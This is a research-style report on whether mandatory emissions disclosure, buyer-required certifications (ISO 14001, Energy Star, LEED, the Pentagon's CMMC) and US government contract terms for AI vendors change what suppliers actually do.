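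The model takes companies' environmental results as given, so it can explain which companies talk about their results but not why some improve them. It also assumes that companies don't lie, though some advertisers do.

### What compulsory carbon reporting changed

To study whether a reporting rule reduced pollution, researchers need data from before and after the rule and a comparison group it did not cover. They subtract the comparison group's change from the reporting group's change, a method called difference-in-differences. If emissions fell by 12% among reporting companies and 4% among the others, they would credit the rule with a reduction of roughly 8 percentage points. This estimate is right only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

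In 2013, Britain began to require listed companies to put their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule covered Scope 1 and 2 emissions and also required a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared British listed companies with listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018.

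Large industrial sites in Europe must report their emissions every year under the EU's carbon market, and independent verifiers check the figures. Downar and colleagues matched 729 of these sites to 127 companies, so they could measure emissions in the same way for British companies and the others, before and after the rule. The British companies cut their Scope 1 emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so lower output does not explain the result. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

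The finding is surprising because each site's emissions were already public. The rule only required a company to add them up and print the total in its annual report, where investors would see it. More than two thirds of the British companies had already been reporting to CDP. Downar and colleagues suggest that the annual report worked as a "pillory", shaming managers with a number that had previously taken effort to find.

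However, the estimate is fragile. Only 24 of the companies were British. A 2020 draft by Downar and colleagues put the cut at 14% to 18% and found that production costs rose by 9%, but the cost increase was no longer statistically significant in the published version. The size of the cut also depends on which years and sites are included. Using a shorter period before the rule gives estimates of about 5% to 10%, while counting closed plants as a response to the rule would give more than 20%.

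The effect did not last either. British companies pulled ahead for about two years, and then the two groups converged. The British companies may have made the cheap emissions cuts and stopped while companies elsewhere caught up, or their own emissions may have risen again. In either case, the 8% average over the period overstates the long-run effect.

The closest thing to a replication is other work on the same British rule. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a reduction in emissions of about 16%, using CDP answers and commercial estimates, which are less reliable than verified figures from the carbon market. Downar and colleagues also cite work by Grewal that found larger reductions among British companies that already reported to CDP, though these were the companies' own figures. The studies agree that emissions fell, but they all examine one rule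 in one country, so they share any problem with that setting. For example, the British rule came with new requirements on other environmental and social matters, which may have contributed to the fall.

Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required large industrial plants, usually those that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, to report their emissions. More than 6,200 plants reported for the first year. They accounted for about half of US emissions, and most had never disclosed their emissions before. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared the US plants with Canadian plants, which had been reporting since 2004.

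American plants cut emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones after the EPA published the first figures in January 2012. If publication had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Fracking could also explain the gap, because it gave American factories cheap natural gas, which emits less carbon dioxide than oil. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices and excluded power plants. The Canadian comparison group was still small, at only a tenth of the sample, and the main results cover only 2010 to 2013.

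Disclosure has changed conduct outside climate policy too. Downar and colleagues describe a US law that made mining companies list safety citations in their annual reports. Mines became safer, even though a regulator had already been publishing the citations. In China, a reporting requirement for listed companies was associated with lower sulphur dioxide and wastewater pollution in the cities where they operated. Such pollution harms identifiable local people, who have a stronger reason to complain than anyone has about a tonne of carbon dioxide.

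### Did the emissions just move?

A company can lower its reported emissions by moving the work that produces them elsewhere, such as by shifting production to a foreign plant, buying a component it used to make, or closing its own boiler and buying electricity. Downar and colleagues could not observe plants outside Europe, so they cannot rule out shifts to foreign plants, although they cite other research on the EU carbon market that found no sign of companies shifting emissions between countries. Their main measure also leaves out Scope 2 emissions, which come from purchased energy, so a switch from making power to buying it would count as a cut.

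Tomar tested indirectly whether offshoring explained the fall in emissions. Makers of cement, glass and similar goods cannot easily move abroad because their products are heavy or fragile relative to their value. If offshoring were the explanation, emissions should have fallen little in these industries, but the cuts were concentrated there. Investment also rose at the companies that owned the plants, and emissions fell relative to an estimate of output, though the emissions result was no longer statistically significant once Tomar added all the control variables.

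Neither study measures what happened at suppliers. This gap is serious because Scope 3 emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers, are on average 11.4 times as large as Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined, according to a CDP estimate quoted in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. At that ratio, if a company cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 8% and its Scope 3 emissions rose by 1%, its total emissions would increase.

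### Why compulsory numbers did better

The schemes differed in several ways at once:

| Scheme | Common unit | Could a company choose what to count? | Compulsory | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green claims on EU products | No | Yes | No | About half vague, misleading or unfounded |
| US voluntary register | Tonnes | Yes | No | Participating utilities reported cuts while emissions rose |
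| Responsible Care | No | Members assessed themselves | Only for members of the association | Members improved more slowly |
| UK annual reports | Tonnes | No | Yes | About 8% cut, fading after two years |
| US plant reports | Tonnes | No | Yes | 7.9% cut |

A common unit is evidently not enough. The voluntary register had one, but each utility decided which tonnes to count. The British and American rules required a total for a whole company or plant, so companies could not report a successful project and omit the rest. The rules also applied regardless of performance, so a company with an embarrassing record could not stay out, as it could with CDP, or join just to look better, as King and Lenox suspected some chemical firms of doing.

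Publishing emissions figures mattered separately from measuring emissions. American plants began measuring in 2010 and had to send the EPA their first reports by the end of September 2011, but the public saw no figures until January 2012. Tomar estimated the plants' emissions for 2008 and 2009 and found no significant change when measurement began. Emissions fell after the public and competitors could see the figures.

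Tomar's best evidence that managers used their rivals' figures comes from 2012, when they could look up emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Plants that were carbon-intensive for their state and industry in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures, though more recent, did not predict the cuts. If managers had only been fixing plants they already knew to be inefficient, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts better. The gap between high and low emitters in the same industry also narrowed, by 20% to 31% depending on the measure.

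Such comparisons need detail. Many of the American reports cover individual boilers or furnaces, so an engineer at a cement works can see how a competitor's kiln performs. A paragraph about a company's commitment to sustainability doesn't provide that information. However, the British rule produced a similar cut in emissions with only a company total, so shame or investor attention may also prompt some reductions.

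Outside verification seems less essential than one might expect. American plants certify their own reports. The EPA runs automatic checks and can fine a plant up to $37,500 a day, but it had taken no enforcement action by the time Tomar wrote. Optimistic reporting could therefore explain some of the American decline, but not the similar decline that the British study found in independently verified figures. Verifiers can also have their own reasons to misreport, as auditors paid by factories did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

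The studies show that published, comparable numbers can change behaviour, but not that purchasing power was the reason. Tomar looked for pressure on the plants from investors, customers or the general public and found no strong evidence of it. The cuts were about five percentage points larger where a state's senators had supported climate legislation, which suggests that managers were acting in anticipation of a law they feared. Downar and colleagues believe that customers, employees and investors supplied the pressure in Britain, but they did not test this.

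This evidence is not enough to credit any single feature. Responsible Care dealt with toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and companies may have found it cheaper to save fuel twenty years later. The evidence is strongest for the importance of publication, because Tomar could observe the same plants before and after it. The case for complete totals rests largely on the voluntary register, where the loophole and the misleading reports are both well documented. The British effect faded, which suggests that even a well-designed requirement may produce only one round of easy improvements.

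### Europe bans vague claims but drops the rules on proof

EU law now regulates the wording of green claims more strictly than the evidence behind them. The Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive took effect on 27 September 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*). Companies may no longer call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They also may not call it "climate neutral" based on carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. The directive bans unreliable sustainability labels too, according to CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive*. A label must now be based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority, so companies can no longer award their own.

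In March 2023 the Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to cover more specific claims, such as "made with 30% less carbon". It would have set common criteria for evidence and required an independent verifier to check a claim before the company used it. Parliament and the member states each agreed a position in 2024 and began to negotiate. On 20 June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the negotiating session planned for three days later did not take place, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

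The proposal then stalled for more than a year. On 4 November 2026 the Commission published its plans for 2027, in which it abandoned 18 proposals (Bonini, 2026, *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*). *Commission work programme 2027* (European Commission, 2026) attributes such withdrawals to a lack of support in Parliament and among the member states. In a statement the next day, Austria's chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026), welcomed the end of the Green Claims Directive, and the head of its retail division said the law would have meant an enormous amount of extra work for shops.

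Before the directive took effect, Gros (2026) pointed out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies would face a ban on unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that a claim is true. Lyon and Maxwell's model describes a similar situation, in which firms risk a penalty for a misleading claim but not for silence. The model predicts that the new rules will reduce greenwashing, but that some companies with good but uneven records will stop talking about those records. Only the largest companies have a separate duty to report under the EU's narrowed CSRD. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, is more optimistic about the ban. In *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, it welcomed the rules and urged governments to apply them promptly. The rules have been in force for about ten weeks, too short a time to tell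 whether companies are responding with better evidence or fewer claims.

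## What happened when buyers made a label a condition of sale?

Suppliers generally got the label, but whether they met its standard depended on who checked. Buyers who relied on the supplier's word were the easiest to fool. US government investigators obtained an energy-efficiency label for a petrol-powered alarm clock, and one defence contractor reported a security score of 104 to the Pentagon, while a consultant put the true score at −142. The energy-efficiency label recovered after laboratory tests became mandatory. The Pentagon's remedy was to require outside certification, but it suspended the requirement in July 2026, before most contractors needed a certificate, because officials believed the cost was driving small suppliers away.

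Researchers who studied carbon reporting could not show that customers caused the cuts in emissions. Customers clearly applied the pressure in four other cases: car makers that required an environmental certificate, federal agencies that had to buy efficient appliances, cities that ordered green buildings, and the Pentagon.

### A certificate for procedures

In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1996. GM set a deadline of the end of 2002, and Ford wanted every factory that shipped parts to it certified by mid-2003. Suppliers that sold mostly to the two companies had little choice but to comply. The standard spread far beyond the car industry, and ISO counted more than half a million certificates worldwide in 2022.

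ISO 14001 certifies a management system, not a level of emissions. To earn the certificate, a factory must write an environmental policy, work out how its activities affect the environment, set its own targets, train its staff, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor paid by the factory then checks that the system exists and that people use it. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, follows the same design.

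Suppose two paint shops release 10 and 40 tonnes of solvent a year, both within the law. If each has the right procedures and a target of cutting its releases by 5%, both can earn the certificate. If both meet the target, they release 9.5 and 38 tonnes a year later. The second shop still releases four times as much as the first, and a car maker that sees only the certificates cannot tell the two apart.

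The Pacific Institute, a research group in California, spent two years investigating ISO 14001. Its report, *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), concluded that the standard could be an excellent tool for companies that implemented it conscientiously. But the standard's designers had not intended it as an instrument of policy, and the institute warned that it could be counterproductive without transparency and accountability.

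Certified factories also differed in how seriously they took the procedures. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, argued that a firm seeking the certificate for legitimacy may not implement the standard well enough to get the environmental benefit. They studied individual facilities and found that environmental performance depended on how well each had implemented the standard. Auditors were supposed to catch the gap between policy and practice at the poor implementers, but evidently had not.

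Other research is more favorable to the standard. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities in 2005 and found that certified ones cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Both findings can be true, because certified factories can do better on average but vary so much that the certificate is a poor guide for a buyer choosing a particular supplier.

Buyers had some influence over which kind of factory they got. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from them. A car maker that files the certificate and never visits should therefore expect less compliance than one that follows up. ISO's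 2015 revision was a modest fix. It requires companies to track their environmental performance with indicators, but still sets no level that they must reach.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is the US government's label for products that use less energy than others of their kind. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required federal buyers to choose labelled products, according to the news organisation InvestigateWest, and all but four states offered consumers rebates on them. Manufacturers therefore had much to gain from the label, and for most products they could get it by submitting their own figures.

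In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether it could get Energy Star labels by fraud. Its staff set up four fake companies with websites and applied for labels on 20 invented products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* reports that the programme certified 15 of them, rejected two and never replied about the other three.

One of the 15 approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. GAO recorded that the programme approved it without looking at the company's website or asking about the claimed efficiency. ABC News' *Government Investigation Faults Energy Star Rating* describes another, an air purifier made from a space heater with a feather duster glued on top. LightNOW's *Ouch! Energy Star Proves Vulnerable to Easy Fraud* (2010) quotes GAO's finding that the programme required independent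 verification of only four of the 20 products. Two of the fake companies received purchase requests from real businesses that had found them on the list of Energy Star partners.

GAO's experiment showed that cheating was easy, but most manufacturers seem to have told the truth even though almost nobody was checking. A year earlier, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme, had tested 60 labelled products and found that all but one met the standard. A sample of 60 cannot rule out a failure rate of several per cent, and ABC News reported that LG and Kenmore had sold refrigerators that did not deserve the label. Appliance makers can buy and test each other's products, which may have kept most of them honest.

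Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme tightened its checks soon after the GAO report. Since 2011, an EPA-recognised laboratory has had to test each model, and an outside certification body has had to review the results, before the model can carry the label. Because a manufacturer can send an unusually good unit to the first test, the certification bodies also retest about a tenth of models each year, many of them bought or taken from ordinary stock. The EPA withdraws the label from those that fail. GAO could no longer get the label for a nonexistent clock in the same way, since the laboratory needs a real one to test.

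### City halls and green buildings

Some California cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a standard from the non-profit US Green Building Council. A project earns LEED points for features such as good insulation or water-saving fittings, and reviewers check the project's documents before awarding a certificate. The rules did not apply to private developers, who could choose whether to follow the standard.

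Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, found that the cities' purchasing rules nevertheless increased private developers' adoption of LEED. A city that adopts such a rule probably has residents who care more about the environment, and its developers might have built green anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities that had a rule with similar cities that did not, and followed both groups over time. They also used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates the part of a cause that is unrelated to hidden differences between the cities.

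Part of the reason seems to be that the rules led local suppliers to invest in green-building expertise, which private clients could then hire, as NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* explains. Suppose an architecture firm must spend $12,000 to train its staff in LEED and earns an extra $2,000 on each certified building. It needs six projects to recover the cost. If private developers in the city would order only three, no firm will train, and those developers will struggle to find a designer. Four municipal buildings bring the total to seven and make the training worthwhile.

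This is the best evidence among the four cases that a public buyer can turn its own condition into a wider expectation. But Simcoe and Toffel measured how many private buildings adopted the standard, not how much energy they used, and the evidence on energy use is mixed. In 2009, Guy Newsham and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council looked at 100 LEED buildings and found that, on average, they used 18% to 39% less energy per square metre than comparable buildings. Yet between 28% and 35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts, and buildings with higher-grade certificates did not reliably use less energy than those with lower-grade ones.

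LEED had mostly rewarded design, but people do not always run a building as its designers assumed. The Green Building Council responded in 2009 by requiring new projects to share their energy and water data for at least five years. That made it possible to spot certified buildings that wasted energy, although they kept their certificates.

### Contractors who graded themselves

American defence contractors often hold information that is sensitive but not secret, such as drawings of an aircraft part. The government calls it controlled unclassified information. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required companies that hold it to meet the 110 security requirements in Special Publication 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These include limiting who can open a file and making users confirm their identity in more than one way.

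At first contractors certified their own compliance and the Pentagon did not check it, according to the legal news service PubKGroup. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors had not implemented the requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). From late 2020 the Pentagon made contractors calculate a score and post it in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, so scores range from 110 to −203.

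A score that a company reports for itself is more precise than a promise, but no more reliable. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and gives whistleblowers a share. The Justice Department has used the law against other contractors and universities:

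| Organisation | Year | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 |

These are large sums for the organisations that paid, but there are about 200,000 defence contractors. If a company puts its chance of a $4.6 million settlement at one in a hundred, its expected penalty is $46,000. A cynical firm could save money by inventing a score if meeting the requirements would cost more than that, and a small firm would probably settle for much less than MORSECORP did. The main deterrent may be employees who know the real score, because a company cannot easily estimate the chance that one of them will report the false one.

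Self-assessments can be too generous even without dishonesty. The Cyber AB, a non-profit organisation that accredits the Pentagon's outside assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements. In *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a weakness to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but it gains nothing by admitting that it assessed itself too generously.

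### Outside certification, briefly

The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified after contractors complained about cost and complexity. CMMC added few security requirements. Its purpose was to find out whether companies met the ones they already had, with checks that became stricter as the information became more sensitive:

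| Level | What the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information unrelated to defence | 110 | The company, every three years |
| 2, certified | Controlled defence information | 110 | A private assessment firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

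To win a contract under CMMC, a company had to reach the required level by the time of the award. Companies at Levels 2 and 3 also had to affirm each year that they still complied. The final rule (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 10 November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The second was due to start a year later and would have generally required certification by a private firm for contracts that involved controlled defence information.

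A shortage of assessors was a worry from the beginning. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. By August 2026 The Cyber AB reported more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, but only about 2,000 contractors had earned a Level 2 certificate. The Pentagon had estimated in its 2024 rule that roughly 77,000 would need one.

Industry sources disagreed about the cause. The Coalition (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, blamed a shortage of assessment firms, which it said also raised prices. *CMMC Bottleneck*, published by ISI, a company that sells compliance services, argued that contractors were not ready. It estimated that assessors could have done 1,496 assessments in one month but did about 120, or 8% of their capacity.

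Both sides could be right. A certificate lasts three years, so by ISI's figure the assessors could keep about 54,000 companies certified. That is far more than were asking for assessments in early 2026, but well short of 77,000. If many unprepared contractors had waited until the deadline, a shortage would have appeared very suddenly.

Cost was the other complaint. The Pentagon's own estimates for an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for the total compliance costs of small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the defence supply base. Most of that money goes on meeting and maintaining 110 requirements that apply with or without an assessor, as The Cyber AB pointed out. Strict checking probably made CMMC look more expensive than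 it was, because it forced some companies to pay for security they had already promised.

GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not planned for the risk that private assessors could not keep up. Officials replied that they could issue waivers. GAO answered that frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of verifying what companies did.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC requirements and gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed high costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" for pushing small companies out of defence work, MeriTalk reported. Stone (2026) noted in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* that industry executives had been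 giving the same warning.

Lawyers disagreed on how far the suspension went. Holland & Knight (2026) advised that the Pentagon could still demand an outside assessment at its discretion. But according to Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* (2026) and BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026), a memorandum to programme managers ruled out new Level 2 certification requirements during the review. The 110 requirements still apply, and for now the Pentagon relies on self-assessment, a limited number of government assessments and the False Claims Act.

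The self-assessment form is at least stricter than the old one. A company must mark each requirement as met or not met, and the system calculates the score. According to BDO, the company cannot submit a score below 88, or one with any three-point or five-point requirement unmet. It can therefore have up to 22 gaps, all of them minor. The government keeps the answers for six years, which gives prosecutors a detailed record if an answer turns out to be false.

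The form does not show whether a company's answers are accurate, however, and it gives a company with a score of 80 a reason to claim eight more points. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted that their own scores were right. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, described two industry surveys in which contractors had grown more confident while their ability to prove their compliance lagged behind. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which conducted the surveys, sell services to these contractors and profit from doubts about compliance. Even so, record scores that contractors doubt or cannot prove are what we would expect to see if the label were being hollowed out.

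Certification had weaknesses of its own. The Cyber AB complained that it had spent much of its effort on documents, some of them worded to match the phrases assessors looked for, with little gain in security. It also described a rule that discouraged companies from upgrading their security, because a company that significantly changed a certified network had to pay for another complete assessment. CMMC still uses a 2020 version of the NIST standard, which NIST replaced in 2024. A company could pass honestly and still be poorly protected against newer attacks, which would be a means–ends gap.

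The task force received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies said CMMC should depend less on assessments of a company at a single moment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short-term and medium-term steps by late October. The pause appears to still be in force as of early December.

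### Why some gates held

A label requirement can fail because the label becomes uninformative or because buyers drop the requirement. ISO 14001 spread around the world, but the certificate did not reliably identify the cleaner factories. CMMC certification would have given the Pentagon much more information than self-assessment did, but the Pentagon suspended it before it became a general requirement. Of the four, Energy Star after 2011 came closest to avoiding both failures. The evidence for its success comes more from the design of its tests than from before-and-after results, since most labelled products had met the standard anyway.

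Energy Star was easier to test for because a laboratory can record how much electricity a refrigerator uses, which is nearly the same as the outcome the buyer wants. An assessor of a management system or a computer network sees procedures and has to infer from them whether the factory will pollute less or the network will withstand attacks.

The cost of checking was also easier for some sellers to spread than for others. If testing a refrigerator model costs $10,000 and the manufacturer sells 50,000 of them, the test adds 20 cents to the cost of each. A machine shop with three defence contracts has to recover the full cost of its assessment from those three. An AI model with thousands of customers is closer to the refrigerator, but it can change after the test.

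The Pentagon's dependence on its suppliers probably mattered most. A federal office that rejects one refrigerator can buy another, but the Pentagon may have no other source for a particular valve. When small suppliers threatened to leave, the Pentagon's own requirement put its supply at risk. California's cities avoided a similar confrontation because they applied LEED to buildings they were paying for, one project at a time, so architects could learn the standard as the work arrived. The Pentagon's rule would have reached tens of thousands of companies within a few years. Its demand created a profession, as the cities' had, and the number of certified assessors grew by nearly three quarters in eight months. But the assessors had invested because they expected a deadline that the Pentagon then removed, and The Cyber AB warned that they might not survive another long wait.

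Private buyers could keep some of them in business. Large defence contractors are responsible for the information they pass to subcontractors, and BDO expects these contractors to keep asking subcontractors for evidence of security whatever the Pentagon decides. A subcontractor that already holds a certificate can offer it as evidence.

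## Who asks AI vendors for safety today, and what do they ask for?

Governments and large companies ask AI vendors many questions, mostly about data protection, accuracy and internal procedures. Few ask whether a model could contribute to severe harm to people outside the contract. The US government has turned many of its questions into contract terms, but it has focused as much on political neutrality as on safety. The Pentagon also blacklisted a vendor that refused to drop two safety limits. Private buyers collect certificates and completed questionnaires, but there is little sign that they use the answers to choose a vendor.

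### One federal clause, three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government can buy from, so its standard terms reach many vendors at once. In March 2026 it released a draft clause for all AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

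Vendors would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so they could have kept any refusals the developer had trained into it. They would probably have had to remove refusals that came from an added filter or from the terms of service.

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that the draft appeared soon after the government ordered all agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to accept similar wording in dealings with the Pentagon.

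GSA also wanted vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles", which required their systems to be truthful and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had broken these principles, the vendor would have had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system.

Vendors pushed back, and GSA published a much narrower draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA limited its licence to the work in the contract, said vendors need not hand over trade secrets or model weights, and promised written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it ended a contract over bias.

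The final version took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. GSA planned to add it to its main set of pre-negotiated contracts in November.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, but not tools that contractors only use internally |
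| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The work in the contract | "Any lawful Government purpose" is gone |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", with diversity policies as an example of dogma | The principles without the example | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective; most of the "unbiased AI" wording is gone |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a system | All reasonable costs | Up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

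Three of the surviving terms concern safety. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the output less truthful. The agency may therefore learn of the change after it has happened. An assistant that answers 20,000 questions a day could give 140,000 answers with weaker guardrails before the notice arrives.

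In the March draft, the seven days began when the vendor identified the change, so a vendor that never measured its guardrails might have had nothing to report. Lyon and Maxwell described the same incentive in environmental reporting, where managers who do not measure can plead ignorance. The notice requirement also covers only changes, so a product whose guardrails start out poor and stay equally poor does not trigger it.

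The government's right to test is more demanding. Agencies may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose, and may suspend a system at any time. Under the June draft, agencies could run these tests unannounced and use benchmarks the vendor had not seen, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A vendor can't easily tune a product to pass such a test. But agencies aren't required to test, and GSA does not appear to have set a passing score.

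The cap on removal costs limits what a vendor can lose. Suppose an agency ends a $2 million order for cause and spends $800,000 on removing the system. The cap limits the vendor's share to $500,000, and the agency pays the other $300,000. That is still a real penalty, though it would have little effect on a large developer.

### Who answers for somebody else's model?

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many were about who is responsible when one company builds a model and another sells it. Palantir, which runs other developers' models on its own platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for how a third party's AI behaves, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia worried instead that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see any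 government data. Microsoft was also concerned about open models.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell through GSA contracts, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that contractors can answer only for what they control. It said they cannot, for example, guarantee that a model is neutral or make its developer reveal every intermediate step. The Coalition submitted the comments to GSA on 3 August, the deadline.

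GSA's spokesperson replied that the agency was integrating feedback to reduce duplicated work, clarify obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. The final text reflects several of the objections. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign control for fully open models, meaning those whose code, training data and weights are all public. Models with only public weights are not exempt.

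The objections are partly reasonable, because a reseller often knows little about how a developer trained a model. But the compromise weakened the evidence that agencies will get. A contractor must make its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors and can rely partly on their attestations to show compliance, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. When a reseller supplies the product, the agency may have to rely on the reseller's assurance that the developer has promised to comply. Contractors must still report a material violation within 72 hours.

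Wiley also notes that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A vendor's usage policy therefore applies only where it doesn't conflict with the clause. Vendors still have more room to restrict use than they did under the March draft, because GSA no longer claims the right to every lawful use.

Civil liberties groups welcomed the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" wording, and one procurement scholar greeted it with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). However, the government can still ask for documents tied to the "unbiased AI" principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but worried that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" as code for opinions they disliked.

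### The White House rules behind the clause

GSA could not drop the neutrality requirement entirely, because a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. In December 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued a memo on how to comply. Agencies must get basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and instructions for users, and must give users a way to report bad answers.

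OMB asked for these documents to check neutrality, though they can also help a buyer judge safety. Its two April 2025 memos deal with safety more directly. One is the purchasing memo that recommended hidden test data and regular monitoring. The other covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that affect matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to benefits. In it, OMB told agencies to test these systems before use, assess their likely effects and keep people able to intervene. These duties fall on the agency, which has to get the information it needs from the vendor.

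On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own instructions for the neutrality rules. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the instructions are mandatory and come with templates for choosing which documents to demand, requesting them in a solicitation and writing the obligations into the contract. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The Pentagon also acknowledges that vendors further from the model's developer will have less information.

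The Pentagon has given vendors a good reason to supply the documents by making them a formal part of each proposal. But these documents concern truthfulness and neutrality, and a model that meets both requirements can still help someone attack a computer network.

### California, the cities and Europe

In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors would attest to, and explain, their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Illegal content includes sexual images of children, so the order covers some serious harm to people who never use the product. The state would rely on vendors' own accounts, but their explanations would give it more to check than a ticked box.

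Newsom also told the state to make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk. A vendor that loses federal business over a safety limit could therefore still sell to California.

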